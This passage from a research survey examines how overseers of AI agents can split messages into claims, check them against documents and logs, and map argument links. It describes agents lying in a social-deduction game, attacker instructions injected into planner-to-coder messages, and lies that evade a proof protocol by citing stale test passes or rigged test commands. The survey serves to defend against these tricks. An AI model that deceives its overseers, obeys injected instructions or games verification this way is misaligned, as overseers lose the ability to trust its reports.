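*Clarify, Then Focus* (Arbuzov, Dave and colleagues, 2026) splits customer-service calls into short statements and labels each with its speaker, its topic, what the speaker is doing (such as offering, asking or refusing) and whether it concerns something actual or only intended. One customer says "After I move, I will get a cell phone", which the system labels as both an acceptance and an intention. Without "after I move", the statement would look like an agreement to buy now.

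Arbuzov and colleagues tested whether the statements helped software decide when the company should stop offering a customer a product. A trained classifier's F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.82. Results were mixed across nine language models. For example, GLM-4.7-Flash improved from 0.45 to 0.58, while Qwen3-32B fell from 0.70 to 0.63. The test included only 66 calls, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

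### When splitting makes the verdict worse

Splitting a message into claims often doesn't help a checker, even though a short claim should be easier to compare with evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small model trained to check claims against documents, found that splitting claims first barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) looked for the reason. They split claims from Wikipedia using the instructions from three existing methods, then combined the verdicts on the pieces into one verdict on each original claim. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

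| Splitting method | Pieces per claim | Weaker checker (AlignScore) | Stronger checker (MiniCheck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| Wice | 3.1 | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9% | 71.1% |

Every method hurt the stronger checker, and two of the three slightly helped the weaker one. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let $A(k_o)$ be the checker's accuracy on the original text and $A(k_d)$ its accuracy on the simpler pieces. Let $e_r$ be the chance that one search brings back bad evidence, and $E$ the combined chance of error from splitting the text and searching for every piece. The change in accuracy is then

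$$A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $E$ is 20% and $e_r$ is 5%. A strong checker that improves from 80% on whole texts to 90% on pieces ends up at 72% with splitting, compared with 76% without it. A weak checker that improves from 55% to 80% ends up at 64% with splitting, compared with 52% without it. The formula is a simplification, and the researchers did not measure the two error rates separately.

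Their other experiments fit the explanation. They built texts from one to nine single-sentence claims and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of pieces. For single-sentence texts, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four pieces, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of pieces was never larger than the number of sentences. Agents' messages often consist of a few plain sentences, so these results suggest splitting a sentence only when it clearly asserts several things.

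Some splitting errors can be repaired. Hu and colleagues sorted the errors into missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning, then had a model look for them and redo the split. On one set of chatbot answers, FActScore's splitting had cut GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 72 to 54, and the revision brought it back to 71.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improved accuracy only when each piece came with evidence chosen for it. When every piece came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting brought no gain on two of the datasets and could even lower accuracy. An overseer that splits a message into claims therefore needs to search the logs separately for each one.

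A careful split can also do almost no harm. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 splits. Eleven had problems; five of these slightly changed the meaning, and none omitted or invented a claim. Correcting them barely changed the final scores. But the source text was ordinary informative writing that wasn't meant to mislead. Agents' messages may be harder to split. In an experiment on agents' emails, described later, extractions from the same message differed.

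The accuracy figures measure only whether the verdict on the whole text is right, not whether the overseer can identify the part that is wrong. A strong model that only has to decide whether to block a short message may do better reading it whole, but splitting the message into claims may be worth some loss of accuracy when the sender needs to know what to fix.

### A claim alone or a claim in context

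Splitting removes context and decontextualisation adds it back, so the two steps partly counteract each other. Wanner and colleagues measured the effect of adding context to claims from biographies written by 12 language models. The checker labelled 33.0% of the bare claims as supported by Wikipedia, and 46.0% of the same claims after context was added.

In a closer comparison, adding context changed 19% of the verdicts, mostly from unsupported to supported. Almost half of the changes to supported involved replacing a pronoun. For example, the checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim when it named Susan Sarandon. Adding context could also expose an error. The checker accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected the claim once it named Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University.

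However, added context can be wrong. In one rewritten claim, the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, "also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui", had begun a wrestling career. The second name belongs to another wrestler, so the checker rejected a claim that was true before the context was added.

Wanner and colleagues' solution, DnDScore, gives the checker both versions and tells it to judge only the short claim, using the long one to understand what the claim refers to. The checker then correctly accepted the claim about the wrestler. Across all the biographies, 51.6% of claims counted as supported, compared with 47.7% when the checker read only the long versions and 35.9% when it read only the short ones. The verdicts therefore depend on context, but a higher percentage isn't necessarily more accurate. The only evidence that DnDScore gets more verdicts right is a handful of examples.

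An overseer could handle messages the same way. It would give the checker the claim "the refund tests passed" to check, along with which order and which test run the sender meant.

### Questions, orders, threats and appeals

A message can persuade without asserting anything checkable. "Why are we still using Supplier B?" is a question, and "Place the order before noon" is an instruction. A splitter designed for fact-checking may discard both as non-claims, so any pressure they put on the receiver is lost.

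Some of these sentences do assert something indirectly. *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (Jo, Visser and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "don't vegan diets lack essential nutrients, though?", which implies that they do. Similarly, "Look at how unethical the meat production industry is" is phrased as an order but makes an accusation.

The researchers wrote 94 rules for turning questions into statements, based on the 2016 US presidential debates and online comments about them. The rules applied to 64% of the questions in that material, and to 48% of those in a BBC radio programme that the researchers had not used when writing the rules. For the radio questions, the rules' output was only slightly closer to human-written statements than the unchanged questions were. One difficulty was that "Would you…?" can imply either "you would" or "you would not", depending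 on the context. Current language models can use context much better than fixed rules, but a wrong guess would still attribute a claim to the sender that it did not make.

Threats and appeals are a different problem, because finding the hidden assertion may not help. "If you don't order by noon, I'll report you as unresponsive" contains a prediction about what the sender will do. The overseer's confirming that the sender can and will report the receiver gives no reason to think Supplier A is cheaper. "Please, I'm counting on you" may contain nothing to check.

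The overseer could keep such sentences in its record with a label, as Arbuzov and colleagues do for requests and refusals, and add labels for threats and appeals. A second check could then test whether each sentence gives a reason for the conclusion or only pressure to accept it. Forwarding only verified claims would remove the pressure more reliably, but it would also remove the ordinary instructions that agents need to delegate work to each other.

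## How can an overseer tell whether a single claim is true?

An overseer needs something to compare a claim with, because close reading alone can't show whether the claim is true. How far anyone can trust the verdict depends largely on what the overseer has available. It can use a reference work to check which country has a certain calling code. To check whether the refund tests passed, it needs the company's own records or proof attached to the sender's message. Some claims can't be settled in any of these ways.

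### Checking against documents

Fact-checking software usually first searches for passages relevant to a claim, a step called retrieval, and then decides what those passages show. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, built a simple system of this kind for scientific claims.

Their program takes a claim and a source text, and scores each sentence in the text on how close it is in meaning to the claim and how many words the two share. It gives meaning a weight of 0.9 and shared words a weight of 0.1, then keeps the five sentences with the highest combined scores. For 94% of the 166 claims tested, those five included at least one sentence that human annotators had marked as evidence. The top sentence alone was marked as evidence for only 56% of the claims. The search was fairly easy because the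 program already had the right document.

The next stage is the entailment test. A small model reads the claim beside one sentence at a time and estimates the probability that the sentence entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The program then combines the five results:

$$P_{\text{support}} = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, p_i^{\text{entail}}}{\sum_i R_i\,(p_i^{\text{entail}} + p_i^{\text{contradict}})}$$

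where $R_i$ is the relevance score of sentence $i$. If the result is at least 0.52, the verdict is "support". If it is 0.48 or less, the verdict is "contradict". Anything in between counts as "not enough evidence".

The entailment model's F1, averaged over the three verdicts, was only 0.32 on the full set of 2,035 claims. The formula probably explains much of this. Half the claims had too little evidence, but the program gives that verdict only when support and contradiction almost balance. If all five sentences are irrelevant, and the model gives each a 2% chance of entailment and a 1% chance of contradiction, the formula still gives 0.67 and the program reports support. The researchers had tuned the threshold on claims that all had evidence.

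Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters read the five sentences together and did much better, scoring 0.64 (Mistral), 0.72 (Llama 3.1) and 0.79 (Qwen3). The researchers then tried a cautious rule that returned "support" or "contradict" only when the language model and the entailment model agreed. This lowered the scores to 0.60, 0.67 and 0.74, because the much weaker entailment model often overturned correct verdicts.

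Checkers also differ in how they treat a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *LLMpedia* (2026) tells its checker to call a claim refuted only if the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise to label unsupported claims as having insufficient evidence. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) also counts a claim as refuted when a thorough search finds no support for it. The second rule can make sense when the collection being searched ought to contain the fact, but the same claim could get different verdicts under the two rules. If sources conflict, an overseer can weigh them with an argument graph, which a later section examines.

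### How accurate are current checkers?

The main public test, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. Each claim comes with its source document, so the checker doesn't have to search. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial system that asks two or three models about each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5% in November 2026, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. Results ranged from 60% on one dataset to 91% on another. Even when given the right document, the best checkers would get about one verdict in five wrong on an even mix of supported and unsupported claims.

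Agents' messages probably don't contain an even mix of supported and unsupported claims. Two of the models inside GauntletScore each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones when used alone. Suppose agents send 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. A checker with those rates would catch about 34 of the 50 but also flag about 105 supported claims, so about three in four of its alarms would be false. Hobbs and Hinson note that false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

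Checkers with equal accuracy can make quite different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a model that returns only a verdict and a probability, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.3% for Jev, but GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23%. An overseer meant to stop bad claims should care more about the share it lets through than about balanced accuracy. Checking a thousand claims cost $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and about 5 cents with Jev.

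The choice of checker can also change how many of a system's claims appear unsupported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool with two checkers. MiniCheck, the small model mentioned earlier, marked 28.8% of them as unsupported, while a language model acting as judge marked 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims failed both checks. The paper treated neither checker as authoritative.

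Finding claims seems to be easier than judging them. *RefVerifier* (2026) checks citations in scientific manuscripts. It detected claims with an F1 of 0.97 on eight real papers, but chose the correct verdict from four options only 71% of the time.

Fact-checking software is less accurate when it has to find its own evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov et al., 2026) compared fact-checkers on four datasets. Replacing search results with evidence chosen by human annotators raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 percentage points. A model could also do worse with poor evidence than with none. On climate claims from social media, the larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 54% without evidence to 35% with search results, which is no better than guessing.

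When the researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger model, a leading commercial one, it also did worse with search results than with the claim alone. A model can judge some public claims from memory because they may have appeared in its training data. It can't do this for a claim about whether the tests for order 81 passed, so an overseer checking agents' messages depends much more on finding the right record.

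### When evidence matches the parts but not the whole

A checker can also reach the right verdict from evidence that doesn't establish it. For example, the claim might be "Supplier B delivered order 81 late in March". One document records that Supplier B delivered an order late, and another records that order 81 arrived in March. Together they match every part of the claim, but neither shows that order 81 was late.

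*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) calls this an aggregation failure and lists other ways cited evidence can fall short. The evidence can concern the wrong person or event, or the right one but with a different date, number or action. It can also seem to support the claim only when read out of context. This last case is close to the half-truth, discussed in its own section below.

A separate entailment model measures the problem by taking all the claims that a system calls supported and counting how many of the cited passages entail the whole claim. The paper tests three methods. In the direct method, a language model gives a verdict and cites a passage. In the slot method, the model looks separately for evidence on who, what, when, where, why and how. The third method, SIFT, does the same but then compares the passages with the full claim and revises the verdict.

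| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, several documents per claim: accuracy | Passages that entail the claim | Gemma 2 9B, one passage per claim: accuracy | Passages that entail the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67.4% | 29.7% | 88.7% | 49.7% |
| Slots | 51.4% | 72.5% | 61.1% | 50.5% |
| SIFT | 53.8% | 68.1% | 78.7% | 59.3% |

The direct method with Llama was correct about two-thirds of the time, but fewer than a third of its "supported" verdicts cited an adequate passage. Using slots greatly improved Llama's citations but made both models less accurate, with Gemma's accuracy falling by almost 28 points. Rereading the full claim restored most of Gemma's lost accuracy but little of Llama's.

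Gemma scored 93.3% when it split the same short claims into atomic claims instead of six fixed slots, so splitting itself wasn't the problem. An overseer can therefore check small claims separately, but it should also check the original sentence against all their evidence together.

The percentages in the table are probably somewhat too low. On claims with evidence chosen by people, the entailment model missed 21% of the passages that were good enough, while only 2% of the passages it accepted were not. The study had no comparable human check for claims with several documents.

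### Checking against the system's own records

Claims about what an agent did are often easier to check, since the system may have logged the event. Ordinary code can then compare the claim with the log, and a confident tone won't affect the result.

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in a game similar to *Among Us*. Six agents move between ten rooms. Five are crew members with tasks to finish, and one is an impostor who can kill them. When an agent reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. Each agent sees only the room it is in, so the group depends on what its members say.

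After a game, GPT-5.5 turns each statement from the meetings into structured claims. A claim can be about where a player was, whom the speaker saw, or what a player was doing, or it can accuse or defend someone. GPT-5.5 also records the player, room and time each claim refers to. A program that uses no language model then rebuilds every player's path from the game's event log, works out which stretch of time the speaker meant, and compares the claim with the path. It can return "true", "false", "wrong room", "near miss" (for example, when a player who claims to have stayed in a room throughout was there only briefly) or "unverifiable".

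A human reviewer found both the extraction and the verdict correct for 199 of 200 claims. GPT-5.5 found 220 of the 223 claims in 20 statements, but this may slightly overstate its recall. On one set of games, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted about 72 claims per game, while GPT-5.5 extracted 60. Either GPT-5.5 misses more claims than the small check suggests, or Claude splits statements more finely.

The researchers ran 270 games with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as players. Crew members have no reason to lie about where they were, yet 15.1% of their checkable statements about places and sightings were wrong. Of their accusations, 45.0% rested on something the accuser had seen, 43.4% on what another player had said earlier in the meeting, and 11.5% on neither.

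Only 1.3% of the impostors' false claims were near misses, and the log flatly contradicted the rest. Even so, when an impostor told a checkable lie in a meeting, the group ejected that impostor only 75% of the time. An overseer with the log would have known that the claim was false, but not necessarily that the speaker was the impostor. About 77% of the crew's checkable claims were true, compared with 63% of the impostors', so a single false claim is weak evidence that an agent is hostile.

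The method works this well because the game engine records every movement. If no entry places a player in the kitchen, the player wasn't there. An experiment described later checks agents' emails against a simulator's logs in much the same way. But company logs have gaps, so a missing record may only mean that nobody recorded the event.

### Rebuilding a message from the claims that pass

An overseer that finds a bad claim still has to decide what to do with the rest of the message. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines messages from a planning agent to a coding agent that combined useful information with an attacker's instruction, such as an instruction to send the results to an outside address.

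Their system first lists what the program may do, using only the original task, trusted records and company policy. The planner's message has no influence on this list. The coding agent then reads the message and writes a program. If the program fails its tests or would do something that isn't on the list, the system rejects it and rebuilds the message:

1. It extracts the claims from the message.
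2. It keeps a claim only if the claim matches an entry in the trusted records and fits the permissions. Partial matches, ambiguous claims and claims without a matching entry are all dropped.
3. It writes a new message using the values in the records, with none of the original wording.
4. The coding agent starts again from the new message, without seeing the old message or the rejected program.

The researchers tested this on tasks that the coding agent couldn't solve without a detail from the planner. Each model had 200 attacked trials in which the coding agent received one message. The table gives the share of these trials that ended in a working program with no forbidden action.

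| Model | Whole message dropped | Message rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5% | 20.5% |

None of the released programs did anything forbidden. This was mainly due to the check on the finished program, since blocking bad programs without rebuilding the message was just as safe. Rebuilding the message lets the work continue. Asking the coding agent to try again with the original message still in view almost never worked, and in a separate test on standard programming tasks, it succeeded in fewer than 9% of cases for every model.

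On those standard tasks, the coding agent didn't need the planner's information, and both Qwen models did slightly better when they retried with the task alone. For example, Qwen3.5-9B solved 85.4% of the problems in one set that way, compared with 82.9% using a rebuilt message. Mistral, however, did better with the rebuilt message.

The main loss from rebuilding a message is information that the trusted records don't contain. In the test, the records always held the correct value of the missing detail, so the message only had to point to it. If a planner had discovered something new, such as an undocumented bug, rebuilding would have dropped its warning. It would also drop reasons and recommendations, such as "we should switch to Supplier A", because a database of approved values has no entries for them. However, rebuilding does remove filler and repetition, which flagging the original message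 would not.

### Making the sender attach the evidence

With Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, the overseer doesn't have to search for records because the sender must supply them with its claims. The sender can't write these records itself, because its tool calls go through a separate service, the signer, which keeps the log and holds the keys. For important calls, another trusted program runs the tool and reports the result, so the log doesn't depend on the sender's own account.

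A receiver also needs to know that a record comes from the log. The signer computes a short digital fingerprint of each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left, and signs that one. Changing any record would change the final fingerprint. To prove that a record belongs to a log of $n$ records, the sender attaches about $\log_2 n$ fingerprints, or 20 for a log of a million. The receiver can check them in about a millisecond without contacting anyone.

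The protocol covers four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a certain person approved something, that the agent reached a certain website or server, and that it wrote a certain file. Each claim gets one of three verdicts:

- **Proven:** a record that someone other than the agent wrote establishes the claim.
- **Unproven:** the claim has no evidence, rests on the agent's own report, or has evidence that shows too little, such as an attempt to connect.
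- **Failed:** the claim is malformed, the records don't pass the check, or none of the attached records says what the claim says.

Much of the difficulty lies in matching records to claims. A test command can be written to report success even when the tests fail, so the protocol rejects such commands. Agents also name their own tool calls, so an agent could ask Alice to approve reading a file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and later cite her approval as permission for a refund. The receiver therefore needs the linked record of what the agent asked Alice to approve.

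Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages built from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 were lies, including invented events, forged records, replayed messages and expired permissions. The protocol rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven, and accepted 10. An unprotected receiver accepted all 712. Ghosh also built models of six existing protocols from their specifications. These accepted between 504 and 712 of the lies, mostly because they verify who sent a message or who authorised a purchase, not whether the sender's claims are true.

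All 10 accepted lies relied on stale evidence. In five, tests had passed, the code had changed, and the tests had then failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender had written a file twice and cited the first version. The records were genuine, but they proved only what had been true earlier. The sender can leave out later records because it chooses which ones to attach.

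A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence, or by comparing a file's fingerprint with the copy it holds. Ghosh has also designed a version in which the sender must attach every record from the claimed event up to the moment of sending.

The protocol rarely rejected honest messages. Of 83 honest messages, it accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven, and rejected 2. Both rejected messages said that the agent had reached a website. This was true, but the site had returned a "page not found" error, which the log recorded as a failure.

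The low error rate applies only to the kinds of lies Ghosh thought of. It doesn't cover, for example, an agent that truthfully reports passing a worthless set of tests. The sender also has to put its claims into a fixed form, and "Supplier A quotes 4% less per unit" fits none of the four kinds of claim. The protocol doesn't check any prose sent along with the claims. Finally, whoever controls the signer can forge any proof.

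### Claims that can't be settled

Even good records can't settle some claims. "Supplier B will probably deliver late again" is a forecast, so the evidence that would settle it doesn't exist yet. An overseer can check the facts behind it, such as how many of B's last ten deliveries were late, and can save the forecast and later compare it with what happens. Hobbs and Hinson's system lists forecasts and opinions in its reports but doesn't score them.

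"The new code is well written" is a judgement of quality, and two competent reviewers might disagree about it. The overseer can ask the sender for something more specific to check, such as which tests the code passes or how fast it runs, though passing the tests doesn't make code well written.

An agent may also report its own intentions, such as "I recommend Supplier A only because it is cheaper." Logs can record what the agent did, but not why, and Ghosh explicitly leaves intentions outside the protocol's scope. Stated plans are easier to check. If an agent says it will rerun the tests before asking for a refund, the overseer can see whether it does, although the receiver may have acted on the message by then.

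Finally, some claims rest on facts that only the sender knows. An agent may have read a web page that has since changed, or learned something in a call that nobody recorded. The overseer then cannot tell an honest report from an invented one. This has to be fixed in advance, by sending such calls through a service that records them.

Treating every unproven claim as false would block more lies, but it would also reject more honest messages. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the protocol marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none. A receiver that treated unproven claims as false would have rejected all 60. Among the 83 honest messages that kept their evidence, it would have rejected 14, while the protocol rejected 2. But it would have blocked the 76 lies that the protocol only marked as unproven.

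If an overseer treats unconfirmed claims as unsupported, the number of mistakes depends on how many true claims the checker can confirm. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the evidence for them. Its rule-based checker confirmed only 54% of the traceable numbers, while Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 97%. Most of the numbers that the rule-based checker did not confirm were in fact supported.

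A strict overseer could also delay warnings. If it blocks every claim the sender can't prove, an agent that notices an early sign of trouble can't report it until it has proof, which may be too late. Ghosh would instead let unproven claims through, labelled as the sender's word and not treated as established facts. An overseer could still require proof before a payment or another step that is hard to undo, while a warning that leads another agent to rerun a test needs much less proof.

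## How accurately can software find which claims support or attack each other?

Checking claims one at a time misses how they support or attack each other. "Supplier A quotes 4% less per unit" may be true, but it matters to the receiver only because the purchasing agent offers it as a reason to switch. Finding such links automatically is part of argument mining, a field that has so far studied almost entirely human writing and speech.

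### Four tasks

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) divides argument mining into four tasks. The first is to find the spans, which are the stretches of text that make up the argument. In the purchasing agent's message, each of the four sentences is a span. A longer message might also contain greetings or background, which the software should leave out.

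The second task is to label each span, usually as a premise (a reason) or a claim. Here "claim" means only a statement that other statements argue for or against, which is narrower than its meaning in "atomic claim". For example, "We should switch to A today" is a claim, and the sentence about the quote is a premise.

The third task is to decide whether two spans are linked, and in which direction. The fourth is to decide whether the link is support or attack. An overseer that has already split a message into atomic claims mainly needs to do these last two tasks, and the third is the hardest of the four.

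### Essays, short arguments and medical abstracts

Researchers train and test the software on corpora, collections of texts in which people have marked the right answers. The best known contains 402 persuasive essays by students, with 6,089 marked spans. Its annotators linked spans only within the same paragraph. A second contains about 290 "microtexts", very short arguments with links marked across the whole text. A third, AbstRCT, contains abstracts of medical trials.

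None of this text closely resembles an agent's message. In an essay, a student argues about a general question, such as cloning, and spells out the reasons so that a stranger can follow them. Agents' messages refer to orders, logs and earlier messages, mix reports with requests, and often leave out why a fact matters.

A model trained on one kind of text may not work as well on another. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, collected 17 English datasets with about 345,000 labelled sentences from sources including essays, Wikipedia, online debates, tweets and company earnings calls. Sentences with and without arguments had nearly the same structure but used different topic words, so a model could often guess the label from the topic. Models that did well on familiar datasets did markedly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers tested only small,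 older models, and only on the simple question of whether a sentence contains an argument.

Relation labelling has the same weakness. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, tested models on 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament speeches. A small Llama model, which other researchers had trained on eight relation datasets, labelled only 21% of the pairs correctly, worse than guessing at random among the three labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without special training, labelled 74% correctly.

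### High scores on separate tasks

The best scores on the standard corpora look much more encouraging. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to find spans in the student essays. The model's F1 was 94.44 out of 100 when they scored each word on whether it was correctly labelled as starting, continuing or ending a span, or as lying outside one. F1 fell to 86.97 when a span counted only if both of its boundaries were exactly right. For example, if the model starts a ten-word span one word too late, it mislabels the first word as outside the span and the second as its start. The word-by-word score still counts the other eight words as correct, but the stricter score counts the whole span as wrong.

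Cakar and Kristensson fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the microtexts to classify relations. The model received two spans that annotators had already marked and chose between support, attack and neither. Its F1, averaged over the three labels, was 0.81. With five examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.72. A fine-tuned model with about half a billion parameters scored 0.79, and they chose it for their finished system because it is far cheaper to run on every pair.

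The two scores don't show that software can build argument graphs that are 81% accurate, because they come from different texts and the relation model was never tested on badly cut spans. The test also used selected pairs, half of them unrelated, whereas most pairs in a complete text are unrelated.

Errors also accumulate. GPT-4.1 found 86.1% of the spans exactly and correctly labelled 79.8% of the support relations. To recover a support link, the model must find both spans and label the relation correctly. If the errors were independent and the two tests had used the same texts, it would therefore recover about 0.861 × 0.861 × 0.798, or 59%, of the links. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since an overseer can usually work with a span that is a word too short. But even with perfect spans, a model that labels each pair of claims correctly 82% of the time, as GPT-4.1 did in the test,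 would label all six pairs in a four-claim message correctly only about 30% of the time. Some of those errors will be harmless, but others can reverse the final verdict, as the next section explains.

### Building the whole graph

Two studies from 2026 measured how well language models build a graph from raw text. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI models up to GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Their system lists the parts of the argument, picks out the main conclusion, and finds which parts support or attack it. It then does the same for each of those parts, and so on down.

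| F1, out of 100 | Exact spans | Links, from raw text | Links, given the annotators' spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 33.0 | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| Medical abstracts | 59.7 | 20.8 | 51.5 |

The researchers identify span detection as the main bottleneck. Most of the span errors were near misses. When the researchers accepted any span that overlapped an annotated one by at least 60%, F1 on the essays rose to about 82. The score of 0.4 for links therefore mostly reflects strict marking. The score of 22.9 is harder to explain that way, because the system had the right spans and still found few of the right links. An older system trained on corpora of this kind reached 55.7 on the essays, working from raw text.

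The same system did much better on 42 short textbook arguments, which averaged about 330 characters and were closer in length to an agent's message. It identified the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases and got 81% of the links right, though the 81% excludes arguments in which the system and the textbook had fewer than two parts in common. Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the graphs varied considerably from run to run, so an overseer might get two different graphs of the same message.

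Unlike most other systems, this one distinguishes undercuts from other attacks. In an undercut, the speaker accepts a premise but denies that it supports the conclusion. For example, someone who replies "A's quote leaves out shipping" accepts that A quotes 4% less but denies that this shows A is cheaper. Undercuts are a natural way to answer a half-truth, so an overseer would want to recognise them. Only eight of the textbook arguments contained an undercut, which is too few to tell how reliably the system finds them.

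*Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) covers conversations, which are more like exchanges between agents. It tests three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, as well as older trained models, and counts a span as found if it overlaps an annotated one by at least half. The table shows the best overall setup, in which Qwen2.5 was given five worked examples and produced the whole graph in one step.

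| Conversations | Share of reported links that were right | Share of real links found |
|---|---|---|
| BBC *Question Time* debates | 44% | 22% |
| Reddit comments on the 2016 US presidential debates | 41% | 17% |
| Players solving a mystery together | 27% | 8% |

The models did worst on the mystery game, which is probably the closest match to agents working together, since the players pool what they know to reach a shared answer. Part of the reason may be that all the worked examples came from *Question Time*. The models also tended to link neighbouring statements, but a quarter of the links in the game connected statements at least three sentences apart.

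Once a model had paired the right two statements, it labelled support almost perfectly and attack fairly well. Most failures came earlier, when the models had to decide whether two statements were linked at all. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might find many more links.

### Twenty claims make 190 pairs

A message with $n$ claims contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 claims make 190 pairs. Few of these are linked. If every claim except the main conclusion supports or attacks exactly one other claim, 19 of the pairs are linked and 171 are not.

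In Cakar and Kristensson's test, GPT-4.1 reported a link for 17.5% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, it would add about 30 false links to the graph of 20 claims. It would also find about 15 of the 19 real links, if it caught 80% of them, as it roughly did in the test. Two out of three links in the finished graph would then be false. The problem gets worse as the number of claims grows:

| Claims | Pairs | Real links | Real links found | False links at 17.5% | False links at 2% |
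|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 15 | 30 | 3 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 39 | 206 | 24 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 79 | 849 | 97 |

The 17.5% comes from very short texts in which every sentence concerns the same question. In a long message, distant claims may be easier to recognise as unrelated, which would make the rate there lower. It could also be higher. Alfano and colleagues tested two methods on ten short debates, and both linked about four pairs in five, whereas annotators of the student essays left two-thirds of the pairs within a paragraph unlinked.

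Models that read a whole conversation at once report too few links instead. The ones Bhargava and colleagues tested missed most of the real links. An overseer may therefore have to choose between a graph with too many links and one with too few.

A single short message causes few problems, as the first row of the table shows, but an overseer that keeps one graph across many messages will soon have hundreds of claims. Cakar and Kristensson let the user restrict comparisons to claims in nearby sections. This removes many false links, but also any real ones between distant parts of the text. Their system also considers each pair in both directions, which doubles the number of decisions to 380 for 20 claims.

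The software found one attack for every 12 supports in a risk report written by a team of AI agents, and one for every four in the first Obama-McCain debate of 2008. One would expect proportionally more attacks in a debate, but nobody had marked the real links in either text, so the ratios don't show how many of the reported links were right.

### Comparing claims with one conclusion

An overseer often cares about one conclusion, such as whether to pay a refund. It could compare each of the other claims only with that conclusion, which takes 19 comparisons for 20 claims. The graph would miss chains in which one claim supports another that supports the conclusion, but it would contain far fewer false links.

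Current models do fairly well at this smaller task. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on whether a text argues for or against a given position. GPT-5.2 classified 91.9% of arguments from debate websites correctly when "for" and "against" were the only options. It classified 78.0% of sentences about eight controversial topics correctly when "no argument" was also an option. Asking each question in four wordings and taking the most common answer raised these scores to 92.4% and 80.4%.

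The extra option may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of texts also differ in other ways. But the models' most frequent error on the second set was treating a neutral sentence as an argument. This again suggests that telling support from attack is easier than telling either from no relation.

### Debating the difficult pairs

In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) tried to improve relation labelling by having models debate which label is correct. One model estimates how likely each label is for a pair of spans. Two others then defend the two most likely labels for two rounds, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is instructed to reject links that the text doesn't justify.

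The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and tested them on 2,407 pairs from 80 student essays, with the annotators' spans supplied. F1 was averaged over the three labels:

| Method | Average F1 | F1 on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the essays (RoBERTa-large) | 0.522 | 0.167 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.578 | 0.412 |
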